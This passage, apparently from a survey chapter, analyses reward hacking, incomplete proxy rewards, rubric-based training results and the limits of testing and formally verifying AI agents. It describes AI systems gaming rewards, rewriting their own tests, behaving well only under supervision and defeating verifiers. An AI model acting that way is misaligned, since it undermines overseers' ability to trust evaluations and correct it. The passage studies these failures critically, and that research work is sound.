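At first, optimising the proxy helps. After the third row, every further gain in the proxy is smaller than the loss it causes in diversity and well-being.

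Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little more and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy counts. (In the recommender example the omitted attributes stop at 0 whatever their floors, because squares grow again below zero and a negative value would free nothing. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources.)

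An attribute at its floor may still be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition for worse outcomes, which is that for every utility level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy, any omitted attribute and any u, however low, optimising the proxy ends in a state worth u or less, provided the attribute's floor is low enough.

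The proof starts with the set of states worth at least u and picks the one with the highest proxy value. Lowering the omitted attribute slightly frees resources that can be spent on a scored one. This raises the proxy, so its maximum must lie outside this set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if compactness fails, a robot can push some incomplete proxy towards its maximum while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

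The compactness condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The condition is met if sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and some technical conditions hold, such as utility being a sum of separate terms. The requirement of a low floor is easier to overlook, but if an omitted attribute cannot fall very far, neglecting it does only limited damage.

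### Freezing attributes and updating the proxy

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the robot hold all omitted attributes constant. The feed would then stop at the second row of the table, with a true utility of 19.48. If the proxy values the scored attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in true utility. But the robot has to avoid changing many attributes that nobody has listed for it, which they expect to be hard to do reliably.

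The human can also replace the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first update, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only when the proxy benefits in full. If the human then builds the proxy from the J most sensitive attributes, small gains in the proxy raise true utility. In the table, ad revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes until all four reach 5, and the human should stop the robot there. The robot must also move slowly enough for the human to update the proxy in time.

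Combining the remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each update, the human names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades off those two while holding the rest fixed. If utility is concave and the resource constraint convex, the process converges to the best feasible state.

All the versions with updates require the human to observe the state of the world and compare the sensitivities of all L attributes, including those left out of the proxy because they were hard to measure. With these versions, the designer does not need to write down a complete objective in advance but must monitor continually.

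### Effective weights and the distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the 1991 model to AI agents. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, N in all.
2. The evaluation captures only K of them, with K less than N.
3. The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent's total effort is finite.
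5. With T tools, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact in a way that matters.

Effort on a quality improves it with diminishing returns, and the true value of the output is a weighted sum of the qualities, with weights wᵢ. Wang and Huang add an assumption that goes beyond the axioms. The agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the same qualities with different, "effective" weights:

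- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored quality,
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unscored one.

Here rᵢ is the weight that the evaluation gives to quality i. The alignment gap λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation rather than the true objective. The distortion index Dᵢ is quality i's effective weight divided by its true weight. It equals 1 − λ for every unscored quality and is higher for every scored one.

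Their main proposition compares the agent's allocation of effort with the best allocation of the same total. The agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unscored quality, and it puts in strictly less if both allocations give every quality some effort. The true value of the output is lower as a result. If an unscored quality received more than its ideal effort, every other quality would have to as well, because the unscored quality has the lowest index, and the total would exceed the budget.

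Suppose each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, all the true weights are 1, and λ is 1/2. The agent then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights. If the evaluation scores only one of two qualities, with a weight of 1, the effective weights are 1 and 1/2, so the agent spends 80% of its effort on the scored quality and 20% on the other. The true value is √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 1.34, about 5% less than the 1.41 from an even split.

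Wang and Huang use the index to rank qualities by how much effort the agent will put into each. For example, if human raters struggle to tell pleasing answers from correct ones, the reward will overweight user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the agent will become sycophantic. The ranking is sound when all qualities have the same true weight and are equally easy to produce. But because total effort is fixed, only an index's size relative to the others matters, so a scored quality with an index below 1 can still get more than its ideal effort, contrary to Wang and Huang's claim that it gets less. In the example above, lowering the evaluation's weight from 1 to 0.9 gives the scored quality an index of 0.95, yet it still gets 78% of the effort, when the ideal is 50%.

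Wang and Huang propose calculating the index before deployment, using the reward model's gradients for rᵢ and expert judgement for wᵢ. Nadaf (2026) implements a version of the index in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, but defines it differently. Nadaf's index measures how poorly a set of test probes covers each quality, so a neglected quality has a high value, whereas its value on Wang and Huang's index would be low. Both indices require someone to list the qualities first, so neither can flag one that nobody thought of.

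### Do more tools make the distortion worse?

Wang and Huang argue that reward hacking gets steadily worse as agents gain tools. The first half of their argument is about coverage. Adding a tool takes roughly constant work, but testing it with every existing tool takes work proportional to the number of existing tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluation that scores one quality per tool would cover at most 18% of the qualities with 10 tools and 2% with 100. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, coverage falls towards zero. This half of the argument follows from the axioms and the assumption that scoring each quality uses at least a fixed amount of the budget.

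The second half is the claim that, with enough tools, the distortion exceeds that of any system with a given level of higher coverage. The proof of this step cites "the monotonicity of distortion" from the main proposition, but that proposition compares an agent with the ideal allocation, not two levels of coverage. No later part of the paper supplies the missing step. Wang and Huang suggest a relevant experiment, in which researchers would give the same model more and more tools and measure the qualities that the evaluation leaves out.

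The square-root example shows that the step can fail. The index of an unscored quality stays at 1/2 whatever the coverage, so the loss of true value is a better test. The table gives that loss when each scored quality has a weight of 1, and when the evaluation's weights always add up to N, so that each scored quality has a weight of N/K.

| Qualities scored | Coverage | Loss with weight 1 each | Loss with weight N/K each |
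|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 10 of 55 | 18% | 4.9% | 31.4% |
| 100 of 5,050 | 2% | 0.9% | 72.7% |
| 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

With weights of 1, the loss peaks at about 5.7% when the evaluation scores a third of the qualities, then falls toward zero as it scores fewer. If it scores only one quality out of 100, that quality has too little weight to draw much effort away from the other 99. If its weight rises to 100, it receives 99% of the effort and about 80% of the value is lost.

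The loss also falls because, in this model, an agent that nobody evaluates has effective weights proportional to the true ones and so divides its effort perfectly. Scoring can therefore never improve on no scoring, and once coverage is below a third, scoring fewer qualities at a fixed weight does less harm. The model leaves out the usual reason for training on a reward, which is that the agent does not yet do what the designers want.

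The assumption that weights add up to N is arguably the more realistic of the two. It puts the evaluation and the true objective on the same scale, so λ means the same thing regardless of the number of qualities. Developers also commonly divide a checklist reward by its total weight, so a checklist with one criterion can affect the reward as much as one with thirty. Wang and Huang's conclusion may well be right for such rewards, but it depends on how the weights scale, which none of the five axioms covers.

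A related corollary states that shrinking the alignment gap does more good when coverage is lower, and it has the same problem. Wang and Huang give an intuition but no proof. With weights fixed at 1, the benefit disappears as coverage approaches zero, because there is hardly any loss left to prevent.

They also consider the objection that a single grader could judge an agent's whole performance, including interactions. They reply that one score is one dimension of feedback, so K is 1 and nearly everything goes unscored. But the true value in their model is also a single number, and a grader whose score always equalled it would cause no distortion. The distortion depends on which qualities affect the score and by how much, and you can't determine that by counting the grader's outputs.

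The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem more loosely, as compression. Under its "proxy compression hypothesis", an evaluator reduces many features of an answer to a simple score, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can score the same. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. The agent and the evaluator also adapt to each other during training, which can entrench the evaluator's blind spots. The hypothesis covers failures that the effort models omit, such as an agent rewriting its own tests, but it makes no quantitative predictions that an experiment could test.

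### What happens to the unscored qualities in practice

Training language models on rubrics is a fairly direct test of what happens when an evaluation measures only some qualities. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a particular question. Another model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on medical and science questions. To separate the effects of a bad judge from those of a bad rubric, they included training runs with a strong judge, which agreed with a panel of frontier models on 92% of criteria. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and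 conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02. Most of the rubric's criteria checked whether an answer contained something, so the effort models predict this pattern. However, the evidence that those criteria caused the decline is only correlational, and all the judges were language models.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal but attributes much of it to the way rubrics add up their criteria. Training raised a small model's rubric score on medical questions from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as many points as a correct decision about urgency,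 and is much easier to produce. The researchers regrouped the criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method, which also voids a group for faults such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the 54.1 from before training.

An agent can neglect even a quality that the evaluation scores, if it can make up the points on other qualities. This problem doesn't appear in Wang and Huang's main model because the true value there is itself a weighted sum, so enough of one quality can always replace another. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor example fits the medical case better, because no amount of punctuality makes up for careless work.

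Scoring the missing qualities can restore them. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) added a precision objective, which rewards answers for being correct and containing only what is necessary. Conciseness was 2.64 points higher on the same 7-point scale than with training on the rubric alone, relevance was 1.30 points higher and factual correctness 0.76, and completeness did not fall. Safety also rose by 1.67 points, although the training did not reward it. Wang and Huang allow for such spillovers, in which effort on a scored quality also improves an unscored one. Where such spillovers are common, an evaluation can help protect qualities it does not score.

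## Why large state spaces cannot be checked evenly

Even an evaluation that scored every quality could apply its scores to only some situations. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a fraction p of conversations. Testers run n conversations, drawn independently from the same source as real use. The probability that they never see the failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the probability p of triggering a failure in each test is one in a million, a million tests will miss it 37% of the time. Testers need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. As a rule of thumb, after n tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n.

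| Failure probability | Tests for a 95% chance of one sighting | Failures a day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every ten days |

Someone also has to recognise the failure. One person judging 3 million conversations at one minute each would need about 25 years of full-time work.

None of these figures depends on how many different conversations are possible. Random tests can estimate the average failure rate in a space of any size, as long as real use resembles the tests. The size of the space, D, matters when the checkers want assurance about every situation, not just the average.

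Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Doubling the length squares the number. A machine that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Most of the 10⁴⁷⁰ are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ prompts would remain. If exactly one prompt triggers a failure and testers draw prompts uniformly at random, with repeats allowed, a 95% chance of finding it takes about three times as many tests as checking every prompt once.

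### Alignment as a conversation

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, draws a much stronger conclusion about large state spaces, that reward hacking in them is "globally inevitable". The argument uses a model in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they agree. The model has these parts:

- There are M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every state a value between 0 and 1.
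- There are N agents, some human and some AI.
- Each objective depends on a set of D states. For a chatbot, a state might be a prompt together with the conversation and any use of tools.
- Each agent has a prior, which is a probability for each state before it learns anything. It also has private information, which narrows the true state down to a set of states that it cannot tell apart. Call this set the agent's cell.
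- Agents send messages that report their current expectation of an objective. The others use each message to narrow their cells and update their beliefs.

The agents agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expectations differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

For example, suppose an objective is 1 if a piece of code is safe to deploy and 0 otherwise. A reviewer who has seen the test logs expects 0.9, and a coding assistant that has seen only the code expects 0.6. Their estimates differ by 0.3, so if ε is 0.1, they have to keep exchanging messages. Nayebi suggests that in current training methods, the messages are human raters' preferences, scores and safety flags, and agreement corresponds to a consistent reward model.

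The model builds on a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start with the same prior, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their estimates must be equal. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that the number of messages needed for approximate agreement has a limit that does not depend on D. Both results need a common prior. Nayebi drops this assumption and measures disagreement between two agents by the prior distance ν, the sum over all states of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

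### A bound from adding numbers

Nayebi's most general lower bound is that, for some choice of objectives, states and priors, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. It holds for every way of organising the conversation and for agents with unlimited computing power.

An earlier version of Nayebi (2025) based the proof on having agents add numbers. Two agents each hold a private whole number from a large range, and the objective is their sum, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each agent estimates the sum by adding its own number to its best guess at the other's. Their estimates will reliably come within ε only if they learn each other's numbers to about that accuracy. Since b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ ranges, this takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, or 7 bits for an accuracy of 0.01. Counting these bits separately for each pair of agents and each objective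 gives the other two factors.

For five objectives (M), ten agents (N) and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 3,300 bits, the size of a few sentences of text. The bound becomes prohibitive only when M or N is enormous. Nayebi's example is a separate objective for every state, which makes M as large as D, the number of states. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that designers should agree on a short list. The theorem does not establish that human values are too fragmented for a shorter set of objectives to summarise them.

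The factor N² also depends on how one counts messages. If every agent hears each message and it counts once, N agents can agree on the average of their numbers by making one announcement each, which takes about N × log(1/ε) bits in total.

### Where the number of states enters

The general bound does not contain D. Nayebi obtains a bound that does by restricting the kind of conversation the agents can have. The cost is then at least on the order of

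M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where every pair of priors is at least ν apart. The restrictions are as follows:

- Draw a link between two states whenever some agent cannot tell them apart. The links must connect all the states, with exactly one route between any two.
- A message of b bits can change the relative likelihood of two states by a factor of at most βᵇ, for some fixed β above 1.
- The agents first reconcile their priors, using a set of equations from the game theorists Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet, and only then work towards agreement on the objective.

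A long chain of states shows how the factor D can arise. Suppose that at every link, two agents disagree by a small factor about how likely one state is relative to the next. These factors multiply along the chain, so the agents disagree about the relative likelihood of the two end states by a factor exponential in D. If each bit can shift a ratio by at most β, removing this disagreement takes a number of bits proportional to D.

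Nayebi defends the limit on messages as realistic because rational agents with limited resources usually change their minds gradually. But the restrictions exclude a much shorter conversation, in which each agent names its cell. Naming a cell takes at most log₂ D bits, or about 1,560 for the prompts of 100 tokens. When there are two agents and only one route between any two states, their cells share exactly one state, so both agents would then know the true state and agree about its value. Nayebi's restrictions prevent this because no message may rule a state out completely and the priors have to be reconciled first. The factor D therefore applies to conversations under these restrictions, not to communication in general.

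Nayebi also proves an intermediate bound for "smooth" conversations, which leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than they began. This bound has ν in place of Dν, and ν adds very little because it is at most 1 in that result.

### How the agents can reach agreement

These lower bounds would mean little if agreement were impossible anyway. Nayebi therefore gives an algorithm with which agents of unlimited computing power always succeed, after at most on the order of

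M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages. For each objective, the argument has three steps.

1. The agents pass their expectations around a network in a fixed order, so that news from any agent reaches all the others within about N messages. As long as two agents disagree, someone soon hears an estimate that it did not expect and can rule out some states.

2. An agent can divide D states into finer and finer cells at most D − 1 times. N agents therefore run out of surprises after about N × D refinements, or N² × D messages. By then, at the latest, a single prior fits everyone's beliefs, and the agents adopt it.

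3. From here on Aaronson's theorem applies. An agent with a correct prior cannot predict which way its own expectation will move next, so the expectation follows a random walk with steps of about ε. It has to stay between 0 and 1, which limits how long the walk can last, whatever the number of states. To make every pair agree on every objective at once, Nayebi allows each pair and each objective only a small share of the total failure probability δ. This is where the high powers of N and M come from.

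With two agents, one objective, and ε and δ both 0.1, the second term is about 1.3 million messages. The first term is four times D, or 4 × 10⁴⁷⁰ for the 100-token prompts, so reconciling the priors accounts for nearly all of the messages. Rounding each message to "low", "medium" or "high" leaves the bound unchanged.

### Agents that have to sample

No real agent can compute an exact expectation over 10⁴⁷⁰ states. Nayebi's bounded agents can only evaluate an objective at a state they choose or draw random states from another agent's prior. Each operation may take longer for a human than for an AI.

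To interpret a message, a bounded agent samples B states and simulates the sender in each to estimate what the sender would have said. But the sender was responding to an earlier message, so each simulation needs another B samples, and so on back to the start of the conversation. After t messages, this takes about Bᵗ simulations. Nayebi uses the previous algorithm's message count as the exponent, so the time to reconcile the priors grows exponentially with N² × D (ignoring logarithmic factors), and the time to reach agreement afterwards grows exponentially with M² × N⁷ / (ε²δ²). Since D is exponential in the length of a prompt, the time is doubly exponential in that length.

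Nayebi works out one case with generous settings, in which two agents share a common prior and a single objective, and ε and δ are both 1/2. An outside observer who reads the conversation should also find it hard to distinguish the agents from ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power, with a tolerance ρ of 1/2. The number of samples and evaluations comes to about 10 to the power of 19 trillion, while the universe contains an estimated 4.8 × 10⁷⁹ atoms. Nayebi's other formulas give much smaller figures for the same two agents when the requirements are looser. All the figures in the table leave out constant factors.

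| The two agents | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Have unlimited computing power | About 2,000 messages |
| Have to sample | About 10³⁶ ⁸⁶⁴ operations |
| Have to sample, and must pass for ideal reasoners | About 10 to the power of 19 trillion operations |

The example is not evidence about large state spaces, because the agents start with a common prior and the calculation therefore does not depend on D. Two agents with only two possible states would get the same figure, although they could reach agreement by telling each other what they had seen. The figure is an upper bound for one procedure, and a better procedure might need far less.

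Nayebi gives a lower bound for agents that use sampling trees. If two priors are ν apart, the agents must in some cases draw on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. The argument uses the sampling arithmetic from the start of this section. If the priors differ only over one rare state, the "needle", and its probability is about ν, an agent will see it about once in every 1/ν samples. Nayebi then sets ν at about e⁻ᴰ, so the number of samples is exponential in D.

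That choice makes the needle far rarer than a typical state. In a space of 100 states, the average probability is 1/100, while e⁻¹⁰⁰ is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A needle with a probability of one in a million takes about a million samples to find, whether the space has 100 states or 10⁴⁷⁰. Finding Nayebi's needle therefore takes exponentially many samples because he makes it so rare, and a large D alone would not require that many.

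A needle this rare also barely affects agreement as Nayebi defines it. If two agents have no private information, their expectations of an objective differ by at most ν/2. When ν = e⁻ᴰ, they agree to within any practical ε before drawing any samples. They search for the needle only because the procedure requires them to reconcile their priors first.

A rare state can matter if the loss in it is enormous. Objectives in the model have to lie between 0 and 1, so giving a catastrophe the value 0 puts all ordinary outcomes close to 1. Telling those outcomes apart then requires a tiny ε, so reaching agreement requires a lot of communication. Nayebi points out that the framework can represent rare events, but leaves open whether agreeing on a specific measure of risk would need less communication than agreeing on full expectations.

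### Is reward hacking "globally inevitable"?

Nayebi bases the claim that reward hacking is inevitable on two of these results: the needle bound for agents that sample, and the bound with the factor D for agents with unlimited computing power. The explanation given is that finite samples systematically underrepresent rare states with high losses. Nayebi repeated the claim in a June 2026 talk, citing the same two results.

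A checker who relies on random samples will almost always miss failures much rarer than one in the number of samples. This follows from the probability that n independent samples all miss a failure of probability p, which is (1 − p)ⁿ, and doesn't require the agreement framework. But concluding that reward hacking is inevitable requires several further assumptions.

First, some agent has to find the neglected state and gain reward there. Nayebi's model has no policies, no training and no proxy reward that differs from a true one, so it cannot show that this will happen. An ordinary user might reach such a state by accident once in a billion conversations, but an agent under strong optimisation pressure might reach it every time or never.

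The lower bounds also describe worst cases. Each shows that some objectives and priors require many resources, without showing how common these are. Nayebi reasons that if agreement is hard even for ideal, cooperative agents, it can only be harder for real ones. This is sound when both face the same problem, but a real agent with an easy problem may need far fewer resources than an ideal agent with the hardest one. Sampling trees also treat the objective as a black box, so they cannot use shortcuts such as the short proof for the bit-reversing function.

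Agents can also agree and still be wrong. Nayebi's framework measures how hard it is for agents to reach a shared view. It assumes that every bounded agent can evaluate the objective at any state, so the agents disagree only about which states are likely. In CoastRunners, everyone could have agreed on the score of every possible race, and the boat would still have gone in circles.

This sense of reward hacking differs from a hackable pair, because whether two rewards form a hackable pair does not depend on how much anyone has checked. A designer can inspect the delivery robot's three places in a moment, but Proxy A is still hackable if the robot can randomise. An exact copy of the true reward is unhackable in a space of any size, even if nobody has tested it. Nayebi's claim that there are "no globally unhackable reward functions" is therefore too strong if "unhackable" has the sense that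 Skalse and colleagues defined. The sampling argument supports only the claim that random tests alone cannot establish that a reward is right in every state of a very large space.

### Does pretraining already supply the bits?

In an online discussion of the paper in December 2025, one commenter raised a different objection. Developers train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text before they train it on any reward. If human values are large, complicated and fragile, but the model could work out nearly all of them from that text, developers would only have to give it a pointer, a short message that identifies the right part of what it already knows.

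Nayebi replied that a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities. Constructing it means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, so the lower bound applies at whatever stage the developers supply the bits. The commenter accepted this but said some bits are much easier to supply than others. Thirty trillion tokens of text hold about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the model can store.

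Both points are correct, because the theorem concerns how many bits are needed, not how hard they are to obtain. Its practical importance depends on which bound one uses. With two agents and an ε of 0.01, the general bound would allow 10¹⁵ bits to cover tens of trillions of objectives, ignoring constant factors and assuming every bit is relevant. The commenter's reply is therefore a good one for any list of values that people could write down. But if M or D is anywhere near 10⁴⁷⁰, no amount of text is enough. Even a large amount of text may also lack the right information about rare situations, since people may seldom have written about them.

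### Choosing what to check

Nayebi recommends concentrating on "safety-critical slices", the parts of the state space where mistakes matter most, instead of aiming for even coverage. Testers would use adversarial sampling to look for inputs likely to cause mistakes, set a separate ε and δ for each slice, and test over several turns of interaction instead of judging single answers. He also recommends using fewer objectives, and in a companion paper he proposes a small set for keeping AI systems under human control.

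Targeted testing can require far fewer conversations than random testing. Suppose one conversation in a million concerns a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the chatbot fails in 1% of these. Random testing needs about 300 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, while testers who can deliberately produce such conversations need about 300.

The same idea can reduce D. If the objective depends on only a few features of a prompt, a state can be a combination of those features instead of the raw prompt. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is a child or whether the agent can spend money, give about a million combinations, which a developer might be able to test. But this smaller number is valid only if the agent's behaviour depends on nothing else. If an odd phrase triggers a failure and is not among the twenty features, tests of all million combinations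 can miss it.

All of this requires someone to identify the slices, and Nayebi's bounds don't include the work of doing so. He describes the choice of benchmarks and protocols as an open problem. The needle example shows why it is difficult. A tester who knows where the needle is can check it with one query, but finding it by random sampling again takes about 1/ν samples. Domain experts can name many dangers without sampling, and records of past incidents can add others, but both are better at finding kinds of failure that somebody has already imagined or seen. The methods of Banihashem and colleagues and of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell depend on human knowledge in the same way.

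People can also disagree about which slices to use. A hospital, a software company and a regulator would probably draw up different lists, and merging them would produce a longer one. Checking five objectives separately in each of 50 slices, each with its own tolerances, turns five tasks into 250. In Nayebi's upper bound for agents with unlimited computing power, this makes the second term 125,000 times larger, although the first term may shrink if the slices are small. An agent that can tell artificial tests from real use may also behave well only in the tests, like the gridworld agent that avoided the shortcut when a supervisor was present.

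Because the list of slices may be incomplete, developers can keep part of the budget for random tests outside them. These tests are unlikely to find a very rare failure, but they put an upper bound on how often failures occur there. If 100,000 random conversations outside the slices show no failure, the failure rate there is probably below 3 in 100,000. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 failures daily.

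## How hard it is to verify an agent from its code

Watching an agent shows only how it behaves in the situations tested. A verifier who has the agent's full program can sometimes learn more, as with the short proof that a bit-reversing function is correct on all 2⁶⁴ inputs. How much more depends on which programs the agent might be. If it could be any program, no general method works. If it is a circuit or neural network of fixed size, a method exists but may take far too long. Estimating how often the agent misbehaves within a limited number of steps takes much less computation.

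### Rice's theorem

A behavioural property of a program depends only on what the program outputs for each input. "Never recommends a lethal dose" is a behavioural property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that, for any non-trivial behavioural property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

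In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply this theorem to AI. They assume the specification already exists as a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" or "false". An agent is aligned if, for every input, the judge returns "true" for that input and the agent's output.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a verifier could always tell whether an agent would ever recommend a lethal dose. Take any program M and any input i, and write an agent that handles every question as follows:

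1. Run M on i and ignore the result.
2. If M stops, recommend a lethal dose.

If M runs forever, the agent never answers, so it never recommends a lethal dose. If M stops, the agent recommends one. The verifier's verdict on the agent would therefore reveal whether M stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every M.

The same construction works for any non-trivial behavioural property. We take a program that runs forever on every input and choose a program G that differs from it on this property. We then replace step 2 with "run G on the question". The new agent behaves like G if M stops and like the program that runs forever if M doesn't.

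Melo and colleagues also describe a more direct way to defeat a verifier. An agent contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the agent's own code and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. The verifier must then either be wrong about this agent or never finish.

It is easier to show that an agent is unsafe than to show that it is safe. A verifier can run the agent on more and more questions for longer and longer, and will eventually find a lethal recommendation if there is one. But if the search has found nothing so far, the agent may be safe or the verifier may not have searched for long enough.

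### Ways around the theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that handles every program, always reaches a verdict and is always right. A verifier that may answer "unknown" can avoid wrong verdicts. For example, it could search for a proof of safety for an hour and answer "unknown" if it finds none. A verifier that always answered "unknown" would never give a wrong verdict either, so a verifier's value depends on how often it reaches a verdict on agents that people want to build.

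Developers can also write the agent and a proof of its safety together. The verifier then only has to check the proof, which takes time roughly proportional to the proof's length. The developers have to find the proof, but they can change the agent's design if they get stuck.

Melo and colleagues prefer to restrict the architecture. They suggest building agents from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, combined only through operations that preserve it. Infinitely many agents can be built this way, and all of them have the property. For example, if a classifier is supposed to output a probability, clipping its output to the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a value in the valid range, whatever the rest of the classifier does.

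Their more ambitious version is an output filter, in which a judge function checks each output before release and the system substitutes a harmless default if the judge rejects it. This works for any model that always produces an output, provided that an acceptable default exists for every input. But the filter guarantees only that the judge approves what is released, so any mistake in the judge becomes a mistake in the system. A judge that sees one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several individually acceptable outputs.

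A language model that runs in a loop as an agent may never stop, even if each of its answers takes a fixed amount of computation. Melo and colleagues propose a step counter that forces the agent into a final state. They say that once halting is guaranteed, other properties such as alignment become decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed length, because the verifier can then try them all, but it can fail if inputs can be arbitrarily long. Consider an agent that receives a number n, runs a fixed program M for n steps and misbehaves exactly when M has stopped by then. The agent always halts, but it is safe on all numbers only if M never stops, so a general method for verifying such agents would have to solve the halting problem.

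Real computers have finite memory, so their long-run behaviour is decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so without outside input it must repeat a state within 2ᵐ steps. A verifier can simulate it for that many steps with little extra memory beyond an m-bit counter, but this can take impractically long. With only 80 bits of memory, a million simulators each running a billion steps a second could need 38 years.

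### Agents that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that these escapes fail for a truly general agent. One argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent proof system that can express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so a verifier that relies on one such system will fail to certify some safe agents. This is a reason to expect some "unknown" verdicts, but a developer needs a safety proof for only one useful agent.

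Another argument, Gumbau Mezquita's reply to Melo and colleagues, relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can check one fixed finite system, although this can be PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE). The reply argues that a self-modifying agent might turn into any finite system, so the verifier would have to check them all. On a computer with fixed memory, however, the agent's code is itself stored in memory, so every version it could turn into is already among the machine's 2ᵐ states. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if the agent can acquire hardware without limit.

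The paper's main new theorem concerns a fixed rule that turns each version of an agent into the next. It assumes that:

- the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour,
- a program that never answers counts as unsafe and is still unsafe after modification,
- at least one safe program becomes unsafe.

Under these assumptions, no program can decide for every agent whether the modification leaves the agent's safety status unchanged. This again follows from Rice's theorem. Whether an agent keeps its status depends only on the behaviour of its current version, and the property is non-trivial because the silent program has it and the safe program that becomes unsafe does not.

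Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether an agent known to be safe now will still be safe in its next version, but this does not follow. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification leaves it able to answer at most one input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so a verifier that always outputs "unsafe" is correct.

The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to question 0, and its next version will answer question 0 the way the current version answers question 1. The current version's answer to question 1 may depend on whether some other program ever stops, so knowing that the current version is safe doesn't help determine whether the next one is.

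The paper also claims that only an agent whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But an agent could rewrite most of its code indefinitely while all its outputs go through a fixed, proven filter that it cannot alter. Its behaviour would keep changing, and the filter's guarantee would still hold.

Gumbau Mezquita also does not think that a second AI system could supervise the first. A supervisor able to understand everything a general agent might do would have to be just as general, and would need its own supervisor. This argument does not apply when the agent has to supply a formal proof, because a program that checks proofs can be short and fixed even if finding them takes great ingenuity.

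A more practical problem is the delay between modification and verification. If a new version starts work before the verifier has finished, it acts without a certificate until the check is complete. Making the agent wait avoids this, but could delay its work considerably if checks are slow and modifications frequent.

### Circuits and neural networks

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs and always produces an answer, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Suppose the 64-bit function from earlier is a circuit, and a second circuit checks whether each answer is correct. Deciding whether every answer is correct was our earlier example of a problem in coNP. It is also coNP-complete, which means that a program can translate any other problem in coNP into it in polynomial time.

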